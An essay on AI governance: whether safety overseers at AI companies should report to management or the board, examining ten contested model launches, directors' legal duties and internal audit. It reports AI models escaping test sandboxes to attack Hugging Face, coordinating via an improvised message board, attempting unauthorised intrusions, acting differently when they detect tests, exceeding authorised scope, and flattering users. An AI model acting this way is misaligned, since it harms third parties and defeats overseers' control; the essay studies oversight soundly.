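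The attorney general wants a court to order changes to OpenAI's practices and make it give up any profits from the conduct, a much larger threat than a $1 million fine. OpenAI responded that the suit singles it out for a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). No court has yet ruled on the allegations. If the state wins, companies will have more reason to keep their safety promises, but also more reason to make them vague, because a vague promise is hard to prove false.

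SB 53 did not cover the attack, and Scott Wiener, who wrote the law, considers that omission a mistake (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). The law treats a loss of control over a model as a reportable incident only if someone dies or suffers bodily injury. It has a separate category for models that deceive their developer.

The rules may soon change. On 18 November the Governor of California announced next steps towards mandatory safety standards. The FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress, would require risk frameworks and independent audits under a single national standard, according to Shumaker's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance* (2026).

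### Directors' duty to monitor central risks

Company law adds a more general duty. Many large US companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI's business arm, are incorporated in Delaware, so Delaware courts decide what their directors owe the company. Since the Caremark case of 1996, those courts have required directors to make a good-faith effort to learn about serious problems. Directors can be liable if they set up no system for reporting such problems to the board, or if they consciously ignore the one they have.

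Shareholders rarely won such cases, and for two decades courts dismissed most of them early. Marchand v. Barnhill (2019) made the duty more demanding. Blue Bell, a Texas company, had sold ice cream contaminated with listeria bacteria, and three people died. Its managers had received repeated warnings about contamination. According to the shareholder who sued, the board had no committee for food safety, no regular time to discuss it and no rule requiring managers to report such warnings.

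Blue Bell's directors argued that the company had to follow food safety regulations and that managers regularly told the board about operations. The Delaware Supreme Court ruled that this was not enough. Food safety was "mission critical" for a company that made only ice cream, so the directors had to try to monitor it themselves. The court allowed the case to continue without deciding whether the allegations were true.

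Boeing's directors faced a similar case after two crashes of its 737 MAX airliner, in October 2018 and March 2019, killed 346 people. In 2021 Vice Chancellor Morgan Zurn of Delaware's Court of Chancery allowed the main claim against them to proceed. According to the complaint, the board had no committee responsible for aircraft safety, and its audit committee, which handled risk, did not cover it. The directors did not discuss safety regularly. No procedure required managers to bring safety problems to the board, and employees had no channel for doing so.

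Boeing had engineers and managers who reviewed safety, but no reliable way to pass their warnings up the company. After the first crash, the directors relied largely on what the chief executive chose to tell them and, in the court's reading of the complaint, treated the crash mostly as a publicity problem. They did not ground the aircraft before the second crash.

In April 2019, Boeing's board set up a temporary committee to review the company's design policies, and that August it set up a permanent Aerospace Safety Committee. The company also created a product safety organisation, whose head reported to both the chief engineer and the new committee. Engineers across Boeing began reporting to the chief engineer instead of the heads of the business units. The directors settled the lawsuit in November 2021 for $237.5 million, and Boeing agreed to add a director with safety expertise and appoint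 an ombudsman for employees.

Boeing made most of these changes before the ruling, so the crashes and the public reaction probably mattered more than the court. The changes did not end Boeing's safety problems. In January 2024, more than four years after the board set up its safety committee, a panel blew out of a 737 MAX in flight because workers had not refitted four bolts.

### Why the duty is hard to enforce

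A shareholder has to show bad faith, which is much harder than showing that directors did a poor job. A board that creates a safety committee, meets four times a year and asks weak questions will usually avoid liability. The duty therefore encourages companies to have a committee and keep minutes, but it doesn't require them to give the committee a veto or set up any particular reporting line below the board.

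Shareholders also bring the suit on the company's behalf, so any damages go to the company, and members of the public injured by a product cannot use it. To get past the first stage, shareholders need detailed evidence of what the directors knew, which they usually obtain by demanding internal records. In 2025 Delaware limited these records mainly to formal ones, such as minutes and board papers. Shareholders can use them to show that a board never discussed safety, but are less likely to find a warning that went no higher than a vice-president.

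Courts are also more willing to enforce the duty when a company breaks the law than when it takes a bad commercial risk. In 2009 the Court of Chancery dismissed claims that Citigroup's directors had failed to monitor the bank's exposure to risky mortgages. SB 53 could therefore be more important than its fines suggest, because an AI company that ignores its own framework breaks a state law, and directors who knew about the breach and did nothing would be easier to sue. A vaguer framework would protect directors more here as well.

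Even a successful claim comes too late to stop a launch. Zurn's ruling came nearly three years after the first crash, and Boeing's insurers, not its directors, paid the settlement.

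## What happened when AI launches were contested?

Ten cases between 2022 and 2026 are documented publicly in enough detail to compare overseers' concerns with what AI companies did. In five, a company released a model without the required review, after a rushed review or despite reviewers' doubts. In the other five, a company delayed, restricted or withheld a model. Only one of those five, involving OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee (SSC), offers good evidence that an oversight body caused the delay.

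Some of the evidence comes from Musk v. Altman, a lawsuit tried in federal court in California in spring 2026. Elon Musk, who helped found OpenAI, accused its chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, of abandoning its charitable mission. The jury sided with Altman and OpenAI, and Musk said he would appeal, according to KTVU's *Federal jury verdict sides with OpenAI's Altman over Elon Musk* (2026). The verdict does not settle whether each witness was right about a particular safety review.

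### Microsoft's test of GPT-4 in India

In late 2022, months before OpenAI announced GPT-4, Microsoft used an early version of the model to answer some Bing users in India. The Deployment Safety Board, a joint Microsoft-OpenAI panel, had not yet reviewed it.

The panel had no chance to object beforehand, so criticism came later from OpenAI's staff. Rosie Campbell, a former safety employee, testified that the model itself was not a huge risk, according to TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope*. She was more concerned about the habit of skipping reviews and said the company needed "to set strong precedents as the technology gets more powerful".

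The panel had an approval right on paper, but neither company has described a reporting line from it to OpenAI's directors. Keach Hagey reported in The Wall Street Journal in 2025 that OpenAI's independent directors learned of the test by chance, when an employee stopped one of them in a hallway after a six-hour board meeting. Management had not mentioned the test at that meeting.

The test went ahead, and Microsoft released a version of Bing based on GPT-4 in early 2023. In 2024 Microsoft first denied that the Indian tests had used GPT-4, then confirmed to The New York Times that they had used an early version and that the panel had approved them only afterwards. The main fact is about as well established as any in these ten cases, because it is supported by both sworn testimony and Microsoft's own admission. It is less clear whether Microsoft's staff ignored the rule or thought that a small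 test did not count as a release.

### Mira Murati's testimony about a skipped review

Mira Murati was OpenAI's chief technology officer in 2023, when the company was preparing another model. She testified in a video deposition that Sam Altman told her the legal department had decided the model did not need to go to the safety panel (Peters, 2026, *Mira Murati tells the court that she couldn’t trust Sam Altman’s words*). Asked whether she believed he was telling the truth, she answered "no", according to Futurism's *Under Oath*. *Ex-OpenAI CTO Mira Murati Testifies About Sam Altman Allegedly Lying to Her* reports that The New Yorker identified the model as GPT-4 Turbo, a cheaper version of GPT-4.

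This was the same panel, with the same approval right. Murati reported to Altman, who had told her that the model could skip the review. She was senior enough to doubt him, but a junior engineer might well have taken the chief executive's word.

OpenAI released GPT-4 Turbo in November 2023, and it is unclear whether the panel reviewed it first. Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, alleged that Altman had released it without a safety review. Molo had yet to prove this, but he asked David Schizer, an expert on nonprofit governance, to assume it was true. According to the Piedmont Exedra, Schizer replied that a board could not accept such conduct even if the model turned out to be safe.

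Murati testified under oath about a conversation she had taken part in. But she also had reasons to judge Altman harshly, since she had reportedly complained about him to the directors before they dismissed him in November 2023, and she now runs another AI company. Her testimony is good evidence that Altman told her no review was needed, but weaker evidence that he lied, because he could have misunderstood the lawyers.

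### Google's Bard

In March 2023 two Google employees who reviewed AI products recommended against releasing Bard, the company's competitor to ChatGPT, because they thought it was not ready despite its safeguards. The New York Times reported the following month that their manager, Jen Gennai, had removed the recommendation from their risk assessment and played down the risks.

The reviewers could only advise. They worked in Google's Responsible Innovation group, and their advice went through Gennai, who led the group, to the executives who made the decision. She said reviewers were not supposed to recommend for or against launching Bard, because it was an experiment. She also said she had corrected inaccurate assumptions and added some risks the reviewers had left out.

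Google opened Bard to the public on 21 March in the United States and Britain, with a waiting list. The company said internal debate had led it to release Bard only as a limited experiment. If so, the reviewers had some effect on the launch, though they did not stop it.

The report relied on two unnamed people, but Gennai confirmed on the record that she had changed the document. The only dispute is whether she weakened or improved it. Google could settle that by publishing both versions, but it has not done so. The dispute would have mattered much less if a rule had required that reviewers' original text reach the decision-makers, with any manager's comments attached separately.

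### One week of testing for GPT-4o

OpenAI released GPT-4o, a model that could hold spoken conversations, on 13 May 2024. Two months later The Washington Post reported that some OpenAI safety staff had felt pressure to rush the tests for severe risks, which they had about a week to complete. One employee complained that the company had planned the launch party before it knew whether the model was safe to release.

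These employees objected to the schedule more than to the model. They had no power to postpone the launch. Under the first version of the Preparedness Framework, test results went to the Safety Advisory Group, which advised management, and the directors could reverse management's decision. The Safety and Security Committee (SSC) was created 15 days after the release.

OpenAI launched the model on the planned date. A spokesperson denied that the company had cut corners but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for staff. A member of the preparedness team, which ran the tests, told the newspaper that the work had been complete but squeezed, and that OpenAI was rethinking its approach.

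The sources were mostly unnamed, but the company's replies support the basic account of a tight schedule. The evidence is less clear on whether the rush led to a wrong decision. The Wall Street Journal later reported that an analysis after the launch found the model too persuasive by OpenAI's internal standards. OpenAI's published results, from August 2024, rated persuasion "medium", a level at which the framework allowed release. If those results are right, a longer review would probably not have stopped the launch, though the staff could not have known this when they began testing.

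### The flattering update of April 2025

A year later, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made ChatGPT too flattering and too ready to endorse users' bad ideas. According to OpenAI's May 2025 account, some of its expert testers had felt before the launch that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the results of its standard tests and of a trial with a small number of users looked good.

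The testers had no formal power, and their impressions went to the staff in charge of the release. The Preparedness Framework didn't apply, because it doesn't cover an update that praises a reckless business plan, even if millions of people use the update.

OpenAI finished releasing the update on 25 April and began withdrawing it three days later, after many users complained. It called the launch decision a mistake and promised to approve a model's behaviour explicitly before each launch. It also promised to block launches over concerns like those the testers had raised, even if the measurements looked good.

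This is a company's account of its own conduct, but it deserves more trust than most such accounts because the company is admitting a mistake. The testers' warnings were vague, and it is easy to judge the decision too harshly in hindsight. If testers also feel uneasy about many updates that turn out fine, blocking every update that worries them would hold back many good ones. OpenAI did not publish how often such worries prove unfounded.

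### The SSC's two formal delays

The strongest evidence that an oversight body has delayed an AI model is the testimony of Zico Kolter, the SSC's chair, in Musk v. Altman on 12 May 2026. Not For Private Gain quotes the transcript, in which Kolter said the committee had twice "sort of formally requested a delay of models". He said its questions or requests for data before a "final review" had also delayed a model on many other occasions. Lopatto and Field (2026), who covered the trial for The Verge, also reported that the committee had formally delayed models.

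The SSC, a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, can now halt a release. But its powers grew over time, and Kolter did not date the delays in the published testimony. In summer 2024, the committee could only make recommendations to the full board. If management accepted a request for a delay then, that would be evidence that the committee had influence without a veto.

In both cases, OpenAI apparently delayed the model. Kolter testified that there had been no pushback when the committee used its authority. Management may have respected the committee or known that it would lose a dispute, or the committee may have asked only for short delays that management did not mind. A three-day delay to finish a test would harm the company much less than a three-month delay that lets a competitor launch first, and it is unclear from the testimony which kind the committee requested.

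The informal delays may matter more. Suppose the company plans to launch on a Thursday, and on Tuesday the committee asks for the results of an extra test that takes four working days. The committee has then delayed the launch until the following week without refusing it or even objecting. The informal delays also suggest that in practice OpenAI waits for the committee's review, at least for some models, as it would have to if the committee had an approval right.

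Kolter was under oath, and opposing lawyers could question him. But he had an interest in making his committee look effective, and he described several events in only a few sentences. OpenAI has not disclosed which models were involved, what worried the committee or how many releases it reviewed. The number of reviews matters because two formal delays in five reviews would suggest a demanding committee, while two in 50 would suggest one that rarely intervenes, or developers who fix problems early.

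### OpenAI's open-weight model

On 11 July 2025 Altman announced that OpenAI would postpone a model it had planned to release the following week. The release would let anyone download the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it works. PhoneArena's *ChatGPT creator's next big thing is stuck in limbo* (2025) quotes Altman's post, in which he wrote that the company needed time to "run additional safety tests and review high-risk areas". He also pointed out that a company cannot take weights back once it has published them, according to The Hans India's *Sam Altman Confirms Indefinite Delay of OpenAI’s Open-Source Model Over Safety*.

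No person or committee publicly objected to the original date. The Safety Advisory Group had its usual advisory role and reported to management, while the SSC and the full board could oversee the launch. OpenAI released two versions of the model on 5 August, about three and a half weeks after the announcement.

According to the documents that came with the release, OpenAI's staff retrained the larger version to be as dangerous as they could make it in biology and cybersecurity, to imitate what a malicious user might do. The Safety Advisory Group examined the results and concluded that even this version did not reach the High threshold.

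An oversight body helped to clear the model, but there is no evidence that it asked for the delay. Altman's posts are a reliable source for the dates and management's stated reason. They don't rule out other reasons, and the model had already been delayed once that summer. The delay could be one of those Kolter described, but he did not name the models, so nobody outside OpenAI can match his testimony to the announcement.

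### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but chose not to make it generally available. The model was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws, so the company gave access to a limited group of organisations that would use it to find and fix weaknesses in important systems.

No one publicly objected in this case either. Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer were responsible for the decision, and the company's policy does not specify whom the officer reports to.

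Anthropic states in its documentation for the model that its Responsible Scaling Policy did not require the restriction. This makes the restriction the clearest case of a choice by management. The officer may have argued for it in private, but could not have cited a rule that required it.

The evidence is the company's own statement about a decision that reflects well on it. The restriction is easy to verify, since ordinary customers could not buy access, but the motive is harder to verify because a limited release can also suit a company that is short of computing power. In June Anthropic released a safer version of Mythos, and Dianne Penn, its head of product management for research, called that launch "deliberately more conservative", according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*.

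### The slowing of GPT-6 Astra

In August 2026 OpenAI slowed work on Astra because its tests could not rule out that the model had reached the Critical threshold for cyberattacks. Astra would be the first model OpenAI released at that level. Nobody outside the company forced the decision, and a White House official told Axios that OpenAI had volunteered the news of the delay. In June, by contrast, the government had asked OpenAI to stagger the release of an earlier model, GPT-5.6 (Stan, 2026, *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release*).

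The Safety Advisory Group could advise against releasing Astra, and the SSC could halt the release. OpenAI's announcements of 1 and 3 September describe the steps that "we" (the company) took and do not mention either body.

OpenAI paused some training, including part of Astra's, for two weeks after its models broke into Hugging Face. It kept some larger training runs for future versions of Astra on hold for longer, and restarted the largest on 28 August after setting stricter security requirements. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) says the company also paused internal work that did not meet the new rules until staff had brought it into compliance.

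OpenAI released the model on 3 September, 27 days after announcing the slowdown. A limited set of organisations received it first, and paying customers were due to get it within days, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*. Access to its strongest hacking abilities remained limited to a small group of trusted testers.

The Preparedness Framework could explain the slowdown, since it required OpenAI to slow development until it had suitable safeguards, as Axios noted. A written rule can restrain a company even if no committee intervenes, though management applies this rule and can change it. Another possible cause is the Hugging Face break-in, which had started a wider change in thinking at AI companies, according to a source in Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks*.

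Employees may also have influenced the decision to pause. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, argued that more of OpenAI's researchers would have left without a pause, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Several senior safety staff had recently left, including the head of safety systems, Johannes Heidecke. Altman explained the pause by saying that the company had always promised to act if capabilities were "outstripping the pace of safety and alignment". The rule and the break-in together seem the most likely explanation, but the public record doesn't exclude a request from the SSC.

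The delay led OpenAI to add monitoring that can stop the model during a task, and to train the model to refuse more harmful requests. In one set of tests, OpenAI found that Astra refused 91.5% of disguised requests for help with cyberattacks, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. In another, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to break into surrounding systems instead of solving its task 56% of the time, while Astra never did.

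However, these are the company's own tests, and OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) acknowledges that Astra's reasoning was harder to monitor than its predecessor's. As Jackson (2026) noted in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, Britain's AI Security Institute reported on 28 September that Astra carried out unauthorised attacks in simulations at a higher rate than earlier OpenAI models. The model often seemed to detect that it was in a simulation, so this result may not reflect its behaviour in ordinary use. But it is a reason to doubt that 27 days were enough, or that OpenAI had tested for the right things.

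### GPT-6.1 Astra

On the same day, The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned for October. The Associated Press' *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (2026) attributed the decision to concerns from the company's researchers. Saachi Jain, the new head of safety systems, publicly explained that the model had become more persistent in completing tasks but "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorization" (quoted in Parks, *OpenAI scraps release of new 'Astra' model over safety concerns*, 2026). It had also done worse than earlier models on tests for deception, according to Jackson.

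OpenAI has published no rule giving the head of safety systems a veto. Jain's team and the researchers are both part of management. The Safety Advisory Group and the SSC had the same powers as in August, but neither appears in these accounts. Jackson calls the decision "seemingly unilateral", meaning that OpenAI made it without any outside authority.

Some reports described the release as delayed and others as scrapped. Both descriptions are fair, because OpenAI abandoned this version but planned to build later ones on the same underlying model.

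The researchers' tests probably turned out badly, and management accepted the result. If so, staff with no formal power to stop the launch still influenced it, which the testers of the April 2025 update had failed to do. This may be because the 2026 concerns came with test scores, whereas the earlier testers had only an impression. OpenAI had also promised in 2025 to take such concerns more seriously, and it was under much more scrutiny after the Hugging Face break-in.

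The decision is harder to dismiss as publicity than most company safety announcements. It came a day before OpenAI's annual developer conference, and some customers said they would switch to Anthropic. Investors had also been reacting badly to talk of unsafe models. These commercial risks make it likely that OpenAI's concern was real, but they do not show who in the company made the decision.

In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*, Fazl Barez, who leads an AI governance programme at Oxford, welcomed the decision and called for a way to determine how the company had made it. OpenAI could meet much of that request without revealing anything dangerous by publishing the date each body saw the test results and what it recommended.

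### Why these cases are not a fair sample

These ten cases became public in different ways, each of which favours a certain kind of story. Companies announced four of the five delays themselves, and they have an obvious reason to publicise decisions that make them look careful. Most of the releases that went ahead came to light through a lawsuit or unhappy employees, who are more likely to describe a warning that management ignored than one it accepted.

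Uncontested approvals leave almost no public record. If a safety team examines a model for six weeks, finds nothing serious and approves it, no newspaper will report the review. Problems that developers fix without argument also go unreported, because there is no dispute to describe.

In an invented example, overseers raise serious objections to 40 launches. Developers resolve 30 of the objections without any delay, and management postpones five of the remaining launches and overrules the overseers on the other five. Leaks reveal four of the five overruled objections, and companies announce two of the five postponements. The public then sees six cases, and management overruled its overseers in two-thirds of them, although the true share across all 40 is one in eight.

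The bias can also run the other way, because overseers can't object to a launch they don't know about. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI director, testified that she learned of ChatGPT's 2022 release from screenshots on Twitter (Lopatto, 2026). She was not surprised, because she was used to the board not being well informed. The directors had no opportunity to contest the launch, so it does not appear among the contested cases. If many launches happen this way, the known cases make oversight look stronger than it is.

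Eight of the ten cases involve OpenAI's models, which probably reflects the trial and close press coverage of the company more than any difference in care between OpenAI and its competitors. No comparable lawsuit has made executives at Google, Meta or xAI testify about their safety reviews. The cases can therefore show that certain things happen, such as a manager editing a risk assessment or a committee's questions delaying a model, but not how often.

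| Case | Who objected | Formal power | Reported to | What happened | Quality of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 test in India, 2022 | OpenAI staff, afterwards | Shared panel had an approval right | No public reporting line to directors | Test began before the review | Strong: testimony and Microsoft's admission |
| GPT-4 Turbo, 2023 | Murati | Same panel, same approval right | Murati reported to Altman | Release went ahead; unclear whether the panel reviewed it | Good on the conversation, weak on the review |
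| Bard, 2023 | Two reviewers | Advice only | Their manager, who changed their assessment | Google released it as an experiment | Good: unnamed sources, but the manager confirmed the edit |
| GPT-4o, 2024 | Safety staff, about the schedule | Advice only | Management | Release went ahead on time | Fair: mostly unnamed sources |
| GPT-4o update, April 2025 | Some expert testers | None | Staff in charge of the release | OpenAI released it, then began withdrawing it after three days | Strong: the company admitted its mistake |
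| Two or more models, dates unknown | SSC | Now a power to halt; weaker at first | OpenAI's nonprofit board | The committee caused delays | Good but brief: sworn testimony without details |
| Open-weight model, 2025 | Nobody named | Safety Advisory Group could advise | Management | Management postponed the release without setting a new date; it came over three weeks later, after the group had reviewed the tests | Good on dates, weak on the cause |
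| Claude Mythos Preview, 2026 | Nobody named | Officer's approval required | Not specified | Management restricted access, though its policy did not require this | Good on the restriction, weak on the motive |
| GPT-6 Astra, August 2026 | Nobody named | Safety Advisory Group could advise; SSC could halt | Management; nonprofit board | Management slowed it, citing its own framework; any committee's role is unknown | Good on dates, weak on who decided |
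| GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 | Researchers | No published veto | Management | Management withheld it; any committee's role is unknown | Good on the reason, weak on who decided |

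## Should overseers report to management or to the board?

The best reporting line depends on the overseer's job. Staff who test a model and fix its faults need to be close to the people who build it, which favours a line to management. A line to the board is better suited to someone who judges whether those tests can be trusted, because that person needs protection from the people who build the model. Most proposals therefore use both lines, at the risk that management and the board each assume the other is dealing with a problem.

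### The case for management

An overseer inside management hears about problems early. If an engineer notices on Monday morning that a model in training has started deleting its own activity logs, a safety researcher on the same floor may know by lunchtime. The directors may only read about it in a quarterly report, if it is included at all. Schuett and colleagues expect internal ethics boards to get information more easily than external ones, because internal members know more people at the company and understand how it works.

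Management can also act faster. An executive can pause a training run the same afternoon an overseer reports a problem, but directors may need days to meet and understand it.

An executive's most important advantage over a committee of directors may be the power to fix a product. The committee can refuse a release, but it cannot retrain the model. An executive controls the engineers, the computers and the schedule, and can assign 20 people to fix the fault. OpenAI did something like this when it slowed GPT-6 Astra to strengthen its safeguards.

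Schuett (2022) argues in *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* that the people closest to a risk should be responsible for managing it. At a research laboratory, the people responsible are the senior researcher in charge of each project and, above them, the executive who runs research. If safety belongs to a separate office that answers to the directors, developers may come to see it as someone else's job. Schuett and two co-authors warn that teams might assess risks less thoroughly if they rely on an ethics board to do it.

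However, an overseer inside management depends on the people under review. Senior managers can disband an internal ethics board at any time, and its members have little protection if they recommend something unpopular. Members may keep their influence for years by staying on good terms with the chief executive, then lose it all in the first serious dispute.

### The case for the board

Managers usually gain from a launch, through bonuses, promotion or seeing their work released. Schuett (2023), in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, points out that the people who develop a model often test it too, and may play down worrying results without realising it. A company's promise to pause if its safeguards are inadequate can also give the people who judge those safeguards a strong incentive to find them adequate, because a pause would be extremely expensive.

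Directors have more distance from a project, but they rely on information from executives, who may tell them what they want to hear. Schuett proposes internal audit as a remedy. This team, which auditors call the board's "eyes and ears", is independent of senior management and reports directly to the board, usually to its audit committee.

An internal auditor tells the directors how far to trust what the chief risk officer reports. If the risk officer reports that a new model answers only 2% of dangerous requests, for example, the auditor might discover that the testers left out the hardest requests. Auditors could also attend meetings and interview staff to check whether the company follows its own safety framework, and employees could bring them concerns that a manager had dismissed.

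When Schuett wrote the two papers, large technology companies had internal auditors, but apparently none who specialised in AI, and the smaller AI laboratories seemed to have no internal auditors at all. Evidence from other fields gives the idea some support. US banks whose risk officers reported to the board did better in the 2007–2009 crisis, and NASA gave its safety engineers a separate line of authority after the loss of the space shuttle Columbia.

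Reporting to the board helps only if directors want something different from managers. In *Public Good or Private Gain?*, Lévesque (2026) compares Google, OpenAI and Anthropic and argues that all three resolve any tension in favour of financial interest, despite their different legal structures. These companies need a great deal of capital. Anthropic, for example, disclosed an operating loss of $1.26 billion on revenue of $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026. Directors who must soon raise money have much the same reason to approve a launch as the chief executive does.

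The claim that companies always put money first is too strong. OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra a day before its developer conference, though the timing was commercially awkward. But Lévesque's broader point is a good reason not to treat reporting to the board as proof of independence.

### Formal and real authority

The economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole distinguished formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision, in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (1997). They explained that the right to decide may give its holder little control, because real authority tends to go to whoever knows enough to choose well.

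Their model has a superior and a subordinate, here a company's directors and its management. The company could launch a product in several ways, some so bad that choosing blindly would be worse than not launching. If the directors know which plan is best, they choose it. If only management knows, it proposes its own favourite, and the directors approve because the proposal is on average better for them than not launching. If nobody knows, the company doesn't launch.

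The example needs three variables:

- *E* is the chance that the directors learn enough to choose for themselves.
- *e* is the chance that management learns enough to propose a plan.
- *α* measures how closely their interests match. Here it is the chance that management's favourite plan also suits the directors.

Management has real authority when it is informed and the directors are not, which happens in a share (1 − *E*)*e* of decisions. Suppose the directors are informed with probability *E* = 0.2, management is informed with probability *e* = 0.9, and management's proposal suits the directors with probability *α* = 0.75. Out of 100 decisions, the directors make 20 themselves, management's proposal prevails in 0.8 × 0.9 × 100 = 72, and in the other eight nobody knows enough to launch. Of the 72 proposals, 54 suit the directors and 18 do not. The directors have the right to reject those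 18, but they approve them because they don't know which ones they are.

Suppose the company appoints an overseer who reports to the directors, which raises *E* to 0.6. If management works as hard as before, unsuitable launches fall from 18 to nine. But managers prepare plans partly because they expect to see them adopted, so *e* falls if the directors choose for themselves more often. If the cost of managers' effort rises with the square of *e*, a common assumption in economics, then *e* is proportional to 1 − *E* and halves to 0.45.

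| Per 100 decisions | No separate overseer | Overseer informs directors | Same, but managers prepare less |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directors choose for themselves | 20 | 60 | 60 |
| Management's proposal prevails | 72 | 36 | 18 |
| Proposals that do not suit the directors | 18 | 9 | 4.5 |
| No launch, because nobody knows enough | 8 | 4 | 22 |
| Launches that suit the directors | 74 | 87 | 73.5 |

In the last column, the directors get slightly fewer good launches than they did without the overseer, which is the best theoretical argument against close supervision by the board. The argument is less persuasive for dangerous products, because the company also makes only a quarter as many unsuitable launches. Losing 14 launches to prevent about 14 bad ones might be a poor trade for a photo app but an excellent one for a model that could help someone make a biological weapon.

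The same reasoning limits when directors should approve a proposal they don't understand. If a good launch gains 1 and a bad one loses *L*, blind approval is worthwhile only when 0.75 > 0.25*L*, which means *L* is below 3. The loss from a catastrophe would be far more than three times the profit from a successful product, so directors who cannot tell whether a model is safe should refuse it or ask for more evidence.

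The model is a theory about organisations in general, and these numbers are invented. It also assumes that managers know what they are proposing, but managers proposing a new AI model often don't. Still, the conditions that weaken superiors in the model include overload and urgent decisions, which are common on the board of a fast-growing AI company. Superiors are also weaker when several of them share a subordinate, so a dual reporting line may weaken both of the superiors it reports to.

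### Reporting to both

The three lines of defence model, which many banks use, is the best-known attempt to combine reporting to management with reporting to the board. In Schuett's version for AI companies, researchers and product managers are the first line and manage the risks they create. Risk and legal staff are the second line, and they help the first line and challenge its work. The chief risk officer, who leads the second line, reports to both the chief executive and the board's risk committee. Internal audit is the third line and reports to the board.

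If a model started deleting its logs, the research lead would have to investigate and fix the problem. The risk officer would check the repair and tell the directors about any serious disagreement. Months later, an auditor might examine whether engineers report such incidents and whether the risk officer's warnings reach the directors intact. Management would still learn of problems early and be able to fix the model, and the directors would have a source of information that does not depend on management.

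Critics object that "when there are several people in charge—no one really is", a line Schuett quotes from Davies and Zhivitskaya. For example, three careful, independent checks that each miss 10% of serious faults would together miss one in 1,000. If each checker is less careful because of the other two and misses half, together they would miss one in eight, more than a single careful check would. Real checks are also not fully independent, because risk staff may see only what the developers choose to show them.

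Schuett proposes making one person accountable for each task. The chief risk officer would be accountable for the risk management process, and companies would avoid splitting final responsibility for a risk between executives. Auditors would look for risks that nobody has taken on. This seems sensible, but it depends on auditors who understand AI, and few people know both auditing and AI. Auditors in other industries have sometimes arrived too late or sided with the managers they were supposed to check.

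The evidence for the model as a whole is thin. In a 2015 survey, 75% of the internal auditors who knew the model said their organisation followed it, but Schuett found no high-quality study of whether it reduces risk. The evidence for internal audit alone is slightly better. In a survey of 37 multinational companies in Germany, managers of audited units perceived a greater fall in risk than managers of other units, but their perceptions could be wrong.

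Internal audit also creates delay. OpenAI spent six months on safety work before releasing GPT-4, and Schuett thinks an auditor would probably still have found flaws in its methods. The board might then have ordered some of the work redone, adding weeks or months. That delay would have been worthwhile only if the methods were inadequate. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) looks for an audit schedule frequent enough to keep up with new models without causing too much friction. It also examines whether companies should use their own auditors or outsiders, who are more independent but have to be trusted with secrets.

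### What OpenAI's overseers knew before the Hugging Face attack

The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 raises the question of whether warnings reach the people who could act on them. OpenAI was running cybersecurity tests on models that were supposed to have no internet access. Its staff noticed signs of trouble about seven weeks before they stopped the tests, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* (Sabin, 2026) describes an alert on 27 June, citing the company's technical report.

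| Date in 2026 | What staff noticed | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | One team saw an AI agent using an improvised message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission | The leaders who handled the July outage did not know about the board or its significance |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raised an alert, which responders traced to agents using the board | On-call staff decided the test did not need to stop |
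| 4–5 July | Heavy activity by the agents caused an outage | The security team opened an incident, fixed some of the flaws and resumed testing within days |
| 19–20 July | Another alert revealed the agents' activity | Staff began stopping the tests and connected the agents to the attack, which Hugging Face had disclosed on 16 July |

Much less is known about when OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee (SSC), the directors who can halt a release, heard of any of this. On 21 July, in the statement that disclosed the company's role, OpenAI (2026) said it was regularly briefing the committee on new security controls, but did not say when the briefings began. Three days later, a spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that the SSC was overseeing the company's review. In September, Not For Private Gain wrote that it was still unknown whether anyone had told the committee about the earlier failures.

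The coalition's wider criticism is that the SSC consists entirely of part-time directors and has no known staff of its own. The restructuring agreements require the company to give the nonprofit the staff and resources it reasonably needs, but the contract setting out this support is not public. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified in spring 2026 that the company is the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety" and called the nonprofit a "grantmaking organization". This suggests that he thinks of safety mainly as management's job, but it doesn't prove that the SSC lacks help, because he was answering a question about staff for safety research.

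OpenAI wrote in *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* that it first understood the attack mainly as a security issue, and only later as a case of models pursuing their tasks in ways nobody wanted. This is a partial defence, because a security team that sees stolen credentials will naturally revoke them and repair the server, as this one did. OpenAI also acknowledged that some early signals could have prompted a faster response, though it noted that this was easier to see in hindsight.

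The incident gives some support to both sides. On 27 June, the only people who could stop the test quickly were staff on call, and a committee of directors could hardly have replaced them. But these staff worked for the organisation that wanted the results, and nobody independent is known to have reviewed their decision. The late-May observation did not even reach the right leaders within management, so changing an overseer's reporting line would not have been enough. A rule requiring any unauthorised internet access by a model to be reported to both the head of safety and the SSC within a day might have helped more.

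The incident also differs from Aghion and Tirole's model, in which nothing happens if neither side is informed. At OpenAI the test was already running, so it continued while nobody understood the danger. Directors who oversee long tests therefore need some automatic reason to pause them.

### OpenAI's reorganisation and its outside assessors

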